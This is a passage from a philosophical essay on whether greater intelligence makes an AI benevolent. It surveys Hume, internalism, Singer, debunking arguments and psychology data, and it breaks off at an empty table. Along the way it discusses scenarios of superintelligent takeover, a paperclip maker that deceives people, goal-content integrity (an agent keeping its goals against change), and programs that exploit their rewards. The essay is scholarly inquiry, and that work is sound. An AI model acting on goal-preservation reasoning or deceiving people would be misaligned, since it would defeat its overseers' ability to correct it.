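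The usual objection is that my needing my own freedom does not commit me to valuing yours. A goalkeeper must keep the ball out of her net. She can see that the opposing goalkeeper must keep it out of his for the same reason, but this gives her no reason to help him. The word "ought" is ambiguous in the claim that others ought not to take my freedom. It may mean only that my purposes require others to leave me alone. Consistency then commits me to the view that other agents' purposes require the same of me, but I can accept this and still ignore them. Or it may mean that others have a reason to leave me alone, but my needing something doesn't show that they have one.

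Gewirth answers that the right begins as a prudential claim, which the agent makes for the sake of its own purposes, and becomes moral when the agent has to extend it to everyone. His defender Deryck Beyleveld published a book of replies to objections in 1991. But extending a prudential claim to everyone seems to produce many prudential claims, one for each agent, and most philosophers have found the argument unconvincing for roughly this reason. Even if the argument were valid, an agent with contradictory views about rights might be excellent at forecasting the weather or designing a factory, so the orthogonality thesis could still be true.

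### Hume and the sensible knave

David Hume thought that reason can direct desires we already have but cannot produce a motive by itself. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (book 2, part 3, section 3), he says reason does two things. The first is to trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone only because he wants to know what he must pay. The second is to find out what causes what. This tells us how to get or avoid something, but if we don't care about the effect, we won't care about its cause.

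Hume adds that a desire can't conflict with reason as a false belief does, because a desire doesn't represent the world and so can't misrepresent it. We can call a desire unreasonable only if it rests on a mistake, as when we fear something that isn't there, or if it leads us to choose means that won't work. So Hume says it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He didn't think this preference was common, since he thought benevolence was part of human nature. He also thought that "calm" passions, such as kindness to children, are so gentle that we often mistake them for reason.

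Stuart Armstrong made much the same point about machines in a joke that Myers and Everett quote. He asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

Hume also considered how to answer someone who understands morality but sees no profit in it. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (section 9), he describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule but quietly takes advantage of the exceptions. The knave is cleverer than the ordinary cheat because he knows which exceptions are safe. Hume says that such people often overreach and get caught, and that they give up peace of mind for "worthless toys". But he admits that anyone who thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer will be hard to satisfy. He adds that an honest person doesn't need an answer, because the thought of treachery repels them.

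This candid admission fits Hume's theory. If goodness depends on a feeling, someone who lacks that feeling will not become good through argument alone.

Thomas Nagel gave one of the best replies to Hume in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If I learn that I will be in agony next month unless I see a dentist now, I have a reason to go, and that reason can move me even if I have no present desire about next month. We can say that I want to avoid the pain, but perhaps I want this *because* I see the reason. Nagel thinks concern for others can work the same way. Someone who sees themselves as one person among others, all equally real, can see another person's pain as a reason to act.

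A follower of Hume will answer that people have a standing desire for their own future comfort, and that the news about the tooth only directs it. It is hard to find a case that would settle this, since the Humean can use a background desire to explain any action that Nagel explains by the agent seeing a reason. But even if Nagel is right that humans can respond to reasons directly, that wouldn't show that every sufficiently intelligent agent does, which the argument from intelligence to goodness requires.

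### The amoralist

The standard case against internalism is the amoralist, someone who understands morality but is not motivated by it. He can tell you which acts are wrong, gives good advice to friends with moral problems, and may publish in ethics journals. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), suggests that psychopaths may be real examples. Externalists, who deny that moral judgement necessarily brings any motivation with it, accept this description of the amoralist as it stands.

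Internalists respond to him differently depending on how strong their view is. According to strong internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. According to conditional internalism, the motivation necessarily follows only if the person meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Conditional internalists can therefore accept that someone who is severely depressed might know she ought to ring her mother and feel no pull to do so, because her depression breaks the usual link between judgment and motivation.

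The conditional version gives little support to the hope that a superintelligence will be good. There is no obvious reason why a machine should be psychologically normal by human standards. "Practically rational" may mean only being good at choosing means to one's ends, in which case it provides no moral motivation. If it means responding properly to moral reasons, we can't assume that a superintelligence will be practically rational, because that is what the argument was supposed to prove.

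Dung therefore grants his opponents the strong version of internalism. A strong internalist has to say that the amoralist does not judge that he ought to keep his promise. He may be using "ought" in what R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to report what other people call obligatory, or he may not have fully mastered the concept. Most strong internalists don't deny that someone could write the papers, give the advice and remain unmoved, only that his statements would express genuine moral judgements.

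Like the amoralist, a superintelligence might say "killing is wrong" and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism does not rule this out, but it implies that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting". Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it does not predict that an agent will acquire a motive once it has learned enough.

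This seems right, and it reveals an ambiguity in the original argument. A highly intelligent agent would presumably know moral truths in the same sense as the amoralist, who can state them and apply them correctly to new cases. But strong internalism concerns the kind of judgement that the amoralist fails to make. Anyone defending the argument would have to show that enough intelligence also produces that kind of judgement.

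John McDowell's view of moral knowledge might help connect knowing what is right with doing it. In papers from the late 1970s, he argued that a kind person sees a situation differently from a callous one. When a friend is in trouble, the kind person sees the trouble as calling for help, and seeing it that way already involves being moved to help. If so, the amoralist is missing something, and one might expect a mind that missed nothing to be kind. But an agent can make up for a missing perception. A colour-blind greengrocer with the right instrument can sort red apples from green ones faster than his customers can. Similarly, Yudkowsky's paperclip maker predicts what people will say about value without sharing their values.

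Dung concludes that a successful objection would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He discusses a proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton that comes closer to this than the argument from internalism does. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Sensitivity to ethical features might then be hard to remove from a generally intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. Dung answers that being good at moral reasoning is still different from wanting to act on it. That is true, but it may not be enough to answer Railton, whose suggestion is about how minds usually develop rather than what is possible. We can find out how far the two kinds of learning go together only from evidence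 about real people and machines.

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to the usual story about the paperclip maker, in which it masters human moral philosophy better than any human so that it can deceive us, yet never uses any of it to question its own goal. He accepted that this could happen but denied that it was trivial. Other doubters add that we can imagine a brilliant creationist just as easily as a brilliant paperclip maker, but we would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

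It is a fair warning against relying on imagination, but the two cases differ. Rejecting evolution makes a creationist worse at predicting where fossils will turn up or how bacteria will respond to a drug, so an agent that wants to predict well has a strong incentive to accept evolution. It is much less clear what a paperclip maker would predict worse by not caring about us.

### Singer's escalator and the debunking argument

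Peter Singer offers perhaps the most appealing account of how reason could lead to concern for everyone. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he accepts that natural selection gave our ancestors a limited altruism towards relatives and partners. He argues that the need to justify oneself to others widened it. Suppose a hunter takes the largest share of the meat. "Because it's me" won't satisfy the others, so he says that whoever made the kill deserves more. But if his rival makes the kill next week, the same reason will count against him. Singer compares reasoning to stepping on an escalator, since we may end up further than we meant to go. Someone who has learned to see their own interests as one set among many in the tribe can come to see the tribe as one among many, and eventually that the suffering of animals counts too.

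This is at least partly plausible as a history of moral progress, but it has two gaps as an argument that any reasoner must become benevolent. The hunter has to justify himself because he lives among people whose agreement he needs, and another reasoner might not need anyone's agreement. He also starts out thinking that his own interests matter, so impartiality requires him to think the same of everyone else's. A paperclip maker doesn't regard anyone's interests, including its own, as mattering for their own sake, so it already treats all interests equally by giving them no weight.

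Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer made a stronger case, one that doesn't start from self-concern, in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). They take up Sidgwick's principle that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of one individual is no more important than the good of any other. They hold that we can grasp this directly by reason, much as we grasp a basic truth of mathematics. Sidgwick had worried that egoism seemed just as rational as universal benevolence, and he never found a way to choose between them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer believe that evolution provides a way to choose.

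Their solution reverses an argument that Sharon Street used against moral realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has had a large influence on our values. People nearly everywhere think that they should look after their own children before strangers' children, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite attitudes would have left fewer descendants. Street asks how these evolved attitudes relate to the independent moral truths that realists believe in. If there is no relation, our values could match the truths only by luck, as if we had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, the realist presumably has to say that perceiving moral truths helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street thinks it is simpler to say that the attitudes made our ancestors behave in ways that left more offspring,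 whether or not the attitudes were true. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument, because its explanation of why we hold a belief gives us no reason to think the belief is true.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that this undermines many moral intuitions, including the special importance we give to ourselves and our families, but they argue that it doesn't undermine universal benevolence. Natural selection would hardly favour giving a distant stranger's good the same weight as one's own, so it doesn't explain why careful thinkers in very different traditions have arrived at something like that principle. On their account, our capacity to reason evolved because it was useful, but we can use it for more than survival required, as we do in higher mathematics. They conclude that reason supports impartial benevolence over egoism, because egoism is much easier to debunk.

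Guy Kahane replied in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument may debunk more than they want. The principle that everyone's good matters equally gives no guidance until we know what is good for someone. Our conviction that pain is bad and happiness good could easily have an evolutionary explanation, and if that explanation debunks the conviction, we are left with no good to promote impartially. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that anyone who has been in pain knows directly that it is bad, which I suspect most readers will find hard to deny. But the principle of impartiality was supposed to have a different kind of support, and a machine that feels no pain might not have access to this direct knowledge.

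Debunking arguments also complicate the claim that a superintelligence would know the moral truths. A machine has no evolutionary past, but one that learns from human writing will absorb attitudes that evolution shaped. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that such arguments raise difficulties even for stating the problem of giving AI the right values. The comparison with mathematics is not entirely reassuring either, because a false moral view, unlike a false claim in arithmetic, may never lead to a contradiction. An agent that started from such a view could reason flawlessly forever without discovering the error.

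Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right and a superintelligence would see that everyone's good matters equally, it might not act on this. Sidgwick believed that such knowledge gives a rational being some motive, but that in humans it is perhaps not usually the strongest one. Derek Parfit, who defended objective reasons, distinguished having a reason to do something from having a motive to do it. A realist like Parfit can therefore hold that the paperclip maker has every reason to stop but will carry on anyway.

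### What each side has to give up

Anyone who wants to keep the orthogonality thesis has to reject at least one premise of the argument. Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral truths. They give up less by this than people often suppose. Häggström, for example, is highly sceptical of moral realism but says that he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. Moral sceptics can accept that there are such truths but deny that intelligence is enough to discover them. Humeans and other externalists can accept both the truths and the knowledge but deny that the knowledge must motivate anyone. Strong internalists believe that moral knowledge must motivate, so they have to say that a superintelligence might lack genuine moral knowledge, however well it could do in an ethics exam.

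Those who accept the whole argument must give up the orthogonality thesis for highly intelligent agents. They must also claim that an agent that stayed indifferent to morality would be worse at predicting or planning, and they have offered the least support for this claim.

Each premise is fairly popular among specialists. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 65.35% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41.18% favoured internalism and 44.80% externalism. If these views were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true figure lower. Many of those internalists will also hold only the conditional version. Among all 1,429 philosophers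 who answered the question, PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* gives 41% for internalism and 39% for externalism. In departments comparable with those in the 2009 survey, internalism fell from 35% to 30% between the two surveys and externalism rose from 30% to 33%.

Votes are a reason not to be certain either way about a philosophical question, though they don't settle it. Häggström recommends giving the Tall Order some probability between zero and one. Someone who gives it a one in four chance, and who thinks a superintelligence would be harmless if the Tall Order were true, should cut their estimate of the danger by a quarter. A writer in *Superintelligence 9*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, is inclined to accept a version of the objection. The writer still thinks we should proceed for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because realism and internalism are both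 uncertain and the risks are large.

Even an agent that acted on the true morality might not spare us. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example, in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells us to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a superintelligence that acted on this morality would turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests that people who could still choose the machine's values could compromise by giving it almost the entire accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for humans.

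## Whether becoming more intelligent changes what an agent wants

Bostrom's compromise over the Milky Way assumes that a superintelligence will keep the values its designers give it. But an agent's goals might change as it becomes more intelligent. It might reflect on them and decide they are bad, or come to care about new things as it learns about the world. If many agents compete, those with certain goals might also die out. These changes are compatible with the claim that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist, but they might make one much less likely.

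### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who worry about losing control imagine a mind like ours but better at everything, which is general intelligence. People who say that any goal is possible mean skill at finding means to a given goal, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. An argument proves nothing if its key word changes meaning on the way. (Rivers have banks, and Maria keeps her savings in a bank, but her savings are not beside a river.)

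Müller and Cannon therefore try using the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. Taking it to be instrumental intelligence, they argue that AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human, is harmless because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the world outside the game and notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A Go program that could think as broadly as the general could presumably also ask whether some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it would be arbitrary to suppose that it could consider killing everyone to improve its chances but couldn't consider that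 question.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon find it hard to believe that it is compatible with every goal. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same. Anyone who denies that it would has to say that such a mind couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the result. Müller and Cannon object that humans reflect on their goals, revise them, and act on the revised goals.

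Häggström replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since it can do whatever we can. It would also act on any goal it adopted, because AI research defines a system's goal as what it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goals, as opposed to its instrumental ones, but he expects it to revise its final goals rarely or never, except in special situations. So he doesn't treat any thoughts as impossible for the Go player. It can consider whether breaking a promise is bad, but it may not conclude that it is.

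He also holds that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. When the Go player considers bribery or its power supply, it is still only looking for ways to win. Müller and Cannon's own comparison supports him, because the general who gives up a battle has revised an instrumental goal but still wants to win the war. To show that a wider view threatens final goals too, they would need a general who surveyed the battlefield and then stopped caring who won. Such generals have probably existed, but their skill as generals doesn't explain why they stopped caring.

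Müller and Cannon consider whether an AI might see that its goals were wrong and still have no motivation to change them. They reply that anyone who adds this assumption must argue for it. Defenders of orthogonality do have an argument, about what would make an agent want different goals.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Häggström imagines that something prompts a paperclip maker to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would reason roughly as follows:

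1. To decide which goal is better, it needs a standard of comparison.
2. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is the number of paperclips.
3. It predicts what will happen in each case. If it still wants paperclips next year, it will make a great many. If it wants healthy wetlands, it will make few or none.
4. By its present standard, keeping the goal is better, so it keeps it.

We can put this slightly more exactly. Let *P* be the number of paperclips, *a* the plan the agent will follow if it keeps its goal, and *b* the plan it will follow if it switches. It would choose *a* because no plan open to it has a higher expected number of paperclips, so

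E[*P* | *a*] ≥ E[*P* | *b*]

Switching can't gain it any paperclips, provided that the result depends only on which plan it follows.

Bostrom calls the resulting motive goal-content integrity, and he expects agents with very different final goals to share it. He thinks it is in a sense more basic than self-preservation. A program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to survive, as long as something keeps pursuing its goal. Dung explains that such an agent can probably reconsider its goal but has no motive to change it.

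The same reasoning applies to good goals. If someone offered the nurse on the burns ward a pill that would help her sleep better but make her indifferent to her patients, she would refuse it, because she cares about them now and foresees that the pill would make her careless with them. If people managed to build a benevolent superintelligence, this would be a reason to expect it to stay benevolent.

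The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, then pursue that". He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he was defending.

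The argument from goal stability is conditional. If an agent has a definite final goal, knows what it is and judges everything by it, the agent has a strong reason to keep it. The argument doesn't show that intelligent agents will be like this. An agent with many competing motives and only a vague idea of them has no single standard for comparing goals. Having a reason to keep a goal also doesn't make an agent able to keep it. A nurse, for example, might become callous through exhaustion without ever choosing to.

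### When changing a goal serves the goal

Exceptions arise when the result depends on what the agent wants and not only on what it does. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip maker and reads its code. The captor threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the paperclip maker adopts its goal. If the paperclip maker agrees, the captor offers to maintain a heap of paperclips as big as Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, containing 10¹⁷ of them. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because that outcome has more paperclips.

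Bostrom describes several reasons an agent might change its final goals. It may lose good deals because possible partners don't trust it to keep its side. If they can inspect its goals, it may win their trust by making promise-keeping a final goal. It may also change its goals to please or frustrate others who prefer that it have certain ones. It might even delete part of a goal to save memory if that part would hardly ever affect its decisions.

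In principle, dealing with others could make an agent benevolent in this way. If its partners would trust only an agent that cared about them, and could tell whether it did, it might make itself care. By the argument from goal stability, it would then have a reason to go on caring even after it stopped needing them. But this works only if the partners have something to offer when the agent makes the change, and if it can't fake caring. Intelligence doesn't guarantee the first condition, and it probably makes faking easier.

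Bostrom also allows that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion, which would give it a good reason to change. Its intelligence would help it become compassionate, but the wish to be compassionate would have to come from something other than intelligence.

### People who change their minds about what matters

Humans often seem to change their final goals without any threat or bargain. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children now but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. They may want the experience of being a parent, which brings that love with it, or they may want to become someone who cares about another person in that way. Bostrom adds that we often let our values drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are.

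Häggström goes further and suggests that human flexibility about goals is a sign of confusion, not intelligence. Because we can't see clearly what we want, we try one aim after another until something suits us, and others can influence us fairly easily. He thinks the human closest to a paperclip maker in dedication is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. An addict is a strange model of clarity, since many addicts wish they didn't want the drug. The example shows that a person can pursue one thing relentlessly, but not that someone who thought more clearly would do so.

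Dung offers two replies to the objection that humans revise their goals. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and that we don't revise these. This is hard to accept, because it would make nearly everything people say they live for, including their children's happiness, a means of staying alive. His better reply is that humans and AI systems may differ. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to get as much reward as it can under a rule set from outside, and getting better at this doesn't change the rule. Some programs that play video games have learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing as their designers intended. Whether a more general system would adopt its reward as its goal is much less certain.

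When people change their values by thinking, they usually seem to start from something else they value. A woman who hates cruelty might give up eggs after learning how farmers keep hens. An ambitious man might equally decide that his occasional pity for rivals is holding him back, and try to get rid of it. Reflection can make someone's goals more consistent, but the result depends on what they cared about at the start and how strongly. This gives some reason for hope about an agent that already cares a little about others, but an agent that only wants to make paperclips has no such concern for reflection to extend.

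### Learning what matters to others

Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. His suggestion is about how an agent first acquires its concerns. For example, a small girl trying to work out why her brother is crying has to notice what he wanted, what he thinks has happened and what would comfort him. Paying attention to these things makes her better at predicting people and also gives her what she needs to treat him well.

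If Railton is right, a callous superintelligence would still be possible, but it might be unusual and take deliberate effort to make. This would be much better evidence that a superintelligence would be kind than an argument about what is possible.

But responding to something can mean noticing it or caring about it. Learning about people does seem to require sensitivity to what hurts and pleases them, though that sensitivity can serve goals other than their welfare, as it does in a skilled torturer. The cognitive deficits of psychopaths, which Railton cites, are some evidence that noticing and caring go together in human development. They are weaker evidence about machines, because a single difference in a human brain might affect both even if neither depends on the other.

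With current reinforcement learning methods, programmers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward. This gives some reason to doubt that an agent needs particular final goals to acquire particular abilities. Dung leaves open whether this also holds for the broad abilities that a superintelligence would need.

Dung notes that a reward must not be too rare if it is to be useful in training. If a program learning the video game Minecraft is rewarded only for finishing the game, it will have hardly anything to learn from, because it will almost never finish by chance. A program that is also rewarded for exploring and for finding new materials has a much better start. So the need to learn may favour some goals over others, but the obvious candidates are curiosity and a taste for collecting useful things, which a mind can have without any kindness.

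### Feeling another's pain

The philosopher David Pearce argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* that sociopaths who know their victims suffer and don't care have failed to understand something about that suffering. He concedes that some of them score highly on IQ tests. But he thinks they can represent only what he calls the formal properties of a mind, which presumably include what it believes and what it will do next, and not what its experiences feel like.

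Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. He thinks a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would have a vastly more developed form of this ability and would understand our feelings better than we do. It couldn't wantonly hurt anyone, because it would feel their pain as its own. He therefore regards callousness as an intellectual failing, which nearly all of us share because evolution favoured creatures that felt as if the world centred on them.

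Someone who has never felt pain plausibly lacks some knowledge about it, but gaining that knowledge would not necessarily make an agent benevolent. A doctor who once had a kidney stone knows very well what a patient with one is going through, though she feels no pain now. So understanding a pain, even from the inside, may not require feeling it at the time. Feeling pain also doesn't always make someone want it to stop. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow certain brain injuries, report that they feel pain but don't mind it. A machine might likewise feel our pain and treat it only as information, without wanting it to stop.

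Even if a superintelligence felt our pain and disliked it, it might want only to end its own discomfort. Someone who can't bear the sight of an injured man can help him or walk away. A superintelligence that could alter itself could do something even easier and switch off its ability to feel our pain. It would keep that ability and help us only if it already cared about us, or at least valued understanding us more than it disliked the pain.

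Pearce could reply that a mind that switched off this faculty would no longer be full-spectrum. That is true, but mainly because of how he defines the term. A reader, G Gordon Worley III, objected that humans feel empathy because they model other people with the machinery they use to model themselves, and that a superintelligence might not model others this way. The reply on Pearce's page distinguishes full-spectrum intelligence from power and concedes that an AI with no feelings at all could "take over the world". So even if Pearce is right about the most complete kind of mind, the first very powerful one may not be of that kind. Pearce also doesn't expect his superintelligence to be friendly to humans in particular. He suggests that it might turn someone's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel".

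### Goals that move and goals that survive

Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, considers how an agent's final goal might change as the agent develops, and asks which goals it could settle on. If orthogonality holds throughout that development, the agent could settle on nearly any goal. If there is one true morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent must follow, it could settle only on that. There might also be a limited number of goals it could settle on, and designers would then have to find out which were good and start the agent close enough to a good one.

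In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, argues that agents don't usually divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. For example, animals without a certain complexity of brain tend not to be social, so they are unlikely to have the values of social animals, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't love an elegant proof. Taylor rejects the strong form of orthogonality, which holds that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. She also rejects the "diagonal" view, inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, that final goals converge as intelligence increases.

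Greater understanding can also undermine a goal by changing the concepts the agent uses to think about it. A monk who has devoted his life to saving souls might come to believe that there are none. He could then care for people's minds, or their bodies, or give up, and his new beliefs don't determine which. Taylor compares such a change to finding that a house has more rooms than one thought, connected differently, so that the old floor plan fits only if one warps it. One could look for the translation into the new concepts that warps the old goal least, but she thinks the choice of how to measure warping is itself more a matter of preference than of rationality.

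This is a good reason to doubt that every goal would survive unchanged in a mind that kept learning, but it doesn't predict benevolence. A brain complex enough for social life makes loyalty possible, but also grudges and a love of rank. "Welfare" and "person" may turn out to be as flawed as the concept of a "soul", so a superintelligence that began by caring about people might find that its goal no longer made sense either. Taylor thinks present human values could not carry over unchanged into a superintelligence. She calls intelligence and values "probably nearly Diagonal", though she admits it is unclear what "nearly" means. She still thinks something like a paperclip maker seems possible.

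*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay of April 2026, argues that selection pressure pushes goals toward valuing intelligence for its own sake. The essay accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. But it disputes that an AI which reflects on itself and keeps improving will remain devoted to some trivial goal left over from training. A paperclip maker has to keep its idea of a paperclip usable as its understanding of physics changes, and must resist improvements to itself that would weaken its devotion. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake doesn't have to do either. The essay expects the rival to win if the two compete for long enough.

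Defenders of orthogonality reply that a paperclip maker can value intelligence as a means and do just as much science. The essay argues that it would still have to use some of its resources to keep its goal intact, and even a small loss could matter in a long competition. As an illustration, suppose the paperclip maker and a rival start with equal resources, and in each round the paperclip maker's resources grow by a factor 0.99 times as large as its rival's. After *n* rounds it has 0.99ⁿ times as much as its rival, which is about 82% after 20 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

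So a lot depends on how long the competition lasts. If one agent gains control of everything after 20 rounds, it may still be the paperclip maker, despite its slight handicap. The essay answers that a sole ruler would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and foresee threats. That is true, but only as a means, and no rivals would be left to punish it for wanting paperclips.

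It is also doubtful that valuing intelligence avoids the burden of translation, because "intelligence" is a much vaguer idea than "paperclip" and an agent that wanted more of it would have to keep deciding what counted. Selection does not always favour the cleverest either. One commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings, and suggested that swarms of simple programs that copy themselves using few resources might beat a few brilliant ones. The essayist replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

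If the argument works, it predicts curiosity, growth and a preference for keeping options open. The essay says outright that love for humans does not follow. The argument counts against benevolence for the same reason it counts against making paperclips. A benevolent agent has to keep track of what welfare is while its understanding changes, and it spends resources on others that a rival would spend on itself. Natural selection can favour helping others under some conditions, but those conditions concern how agents depend on one another, not how intelligent they are.

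*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about present AI. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison that might have killed it, so its sense of taste prevents a mistake that natural selection would otherwise weed out through death. The paper argues that evolution built up many such mechanisms, which check one another, and that intelligence depends on them to pick out what is relevant. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has some 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, too many for any machine to examine. On this account, an agent with a single goal and no other sense of what matters could not cope with the real world.

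But a chess program doesn't examine every possibility either. It chooses which positions to examine by estimating how likely they are to lead to a win. It can therefore judge what is relevant without any concern for its opponent. The paper makes a good case that intelligence needs some way to rank what deserves attention, but it doesn't show that other people's welfare must rank highly. Its own account of evolution suggests the reverse, since it holds that natural selection promotes selfishness and leads organisms to see others first of all as rivals.

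The paper's hope for AI rests instead on how language models are made. These models learn to predict text, so they did not have to compete for food or mates, and developers select them for being useful to people. They also absorb human values from what people have written. The paper claims that if someone asked such a model to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible, there is no chance it would propose human flesh as a raw material.

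That is too confident, because a model that learns from human writing can continue a villain's speech as well as a doctor's. Developers also train models to succeed at tasks, and this training can reward plans that work even if a decent person wouldn't have thought of them. Even if the paper is right about how these models will behave, their kindness would come from the texts and the people who judged their answers. A model trained on a slave-trading company's letters and judged by the company's directors might become just as good at planning and learn to value what the directors valued.

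## Whether more intelligent people are kinder

Some clever people have backed slave-trading companies. The philosopher John Locke, for example, owned shares in the Royal African Company. People who argue about whether intelligence makes anyone good often cite cases like this, and both sides have many to choose from.

### Scientists for and against Hitler

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson says he believes that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He describes the Second World War as a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. Some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but he considers them "mostly mediocrities" who resented better colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the only exceptions. The Allies had Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi, John von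 Neumann and Alan Turing. Aaronson concludes that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the cleverer people. Dung, who defends orthogonality, mentions the same pattern as a reason someone might doubt it. He adds that most of the outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the German population.

But many of those researchers had little choice. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics from the universities, and Fermi left Italy in 1938 after Mussolini's racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. It doesn't take unusual moral insight to oppose a government that persecutes your family. Aaronson also looks mainly at the very best scientists and philosophers. German doctors were highly educated, and by the historian Michael Kater's count about 45% of them joined the Nazi Party, a far larger share than in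 the population as a whole. When the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg, Hermann Göring scored 138, and even the lowest scorer, Julius Streicher, got 106. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had excellent physicists and imprisoned some of them.

Armstrong begins his defence of the orthogonality thesis with a list of brilliant scientists whose morals varied widely, which suggests that intelligence does not reliably make people kinder. He counts Darwin and Einstein as humanitarian (Einstein only outside his private life), the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral and Newton as vindictive. He thinks few scientists have been in a position to do real evil, but names four who did. Oswald Teichmüller was a gifted mathematician and committed Nazi. Philipp Lenard won a Nobel Prize and campaigned against "Jewish physics". Ted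 Kaczynski left a career in mathematics and posted bombs to strangers. Shirō Ishii ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners.

This list shows that high intelligence doesn't rule out cruelty, at least within the human range. Armstrong says only that it hints at something more, which is fair. A list of wicked geniuses doesn't show that geniuses are as wicked as everyone else on average, just as a list of tall women doesn't show that women are as tall as men on average. Finding that out requires measuring large numbers of people who aren't famous.

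Aaronson says that at most he believes in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", that intelligence and goals are not quite at right angles. For human beings, we can calculate such an angle from two sets of scores. If we subtract the average from each set and treat the results as two arrows, the correlation between the sets is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A correlation of 0 means a right angle, and 0.5 means 60 degrees.

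### What people report about themselves

Psychologists have given intelligence tests and personality questionnaires to hundreds of thousands of people. Most of the questionnaires measure the "Big Five" personality traits, including agreeableness, which covers how considerate, trusting and cooperative someone is.

In a meta-analysis titled *Personality and Intelligence*, Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022) pooled 272 samples, with 162,636 people in total, and found an average correlation of 0.00 between intelligence and agreeableness. The correlation with openness, which includes curiosity about ideas, was 0.17. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, pooled an even larger set of studies and found a correlation of −0.01 for agreeableness.

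The correlation was not exactly zero everywhere. Anglim and colleagues estimate that its true value varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so it might easily be 0.1 in one population and −0.1 in another. But agreeableness is a broad trait. It includes being polite and giving way in arguments, and a compassionate person may do neither. Narrower scales come closer to benevolence:

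| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | People | Samples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
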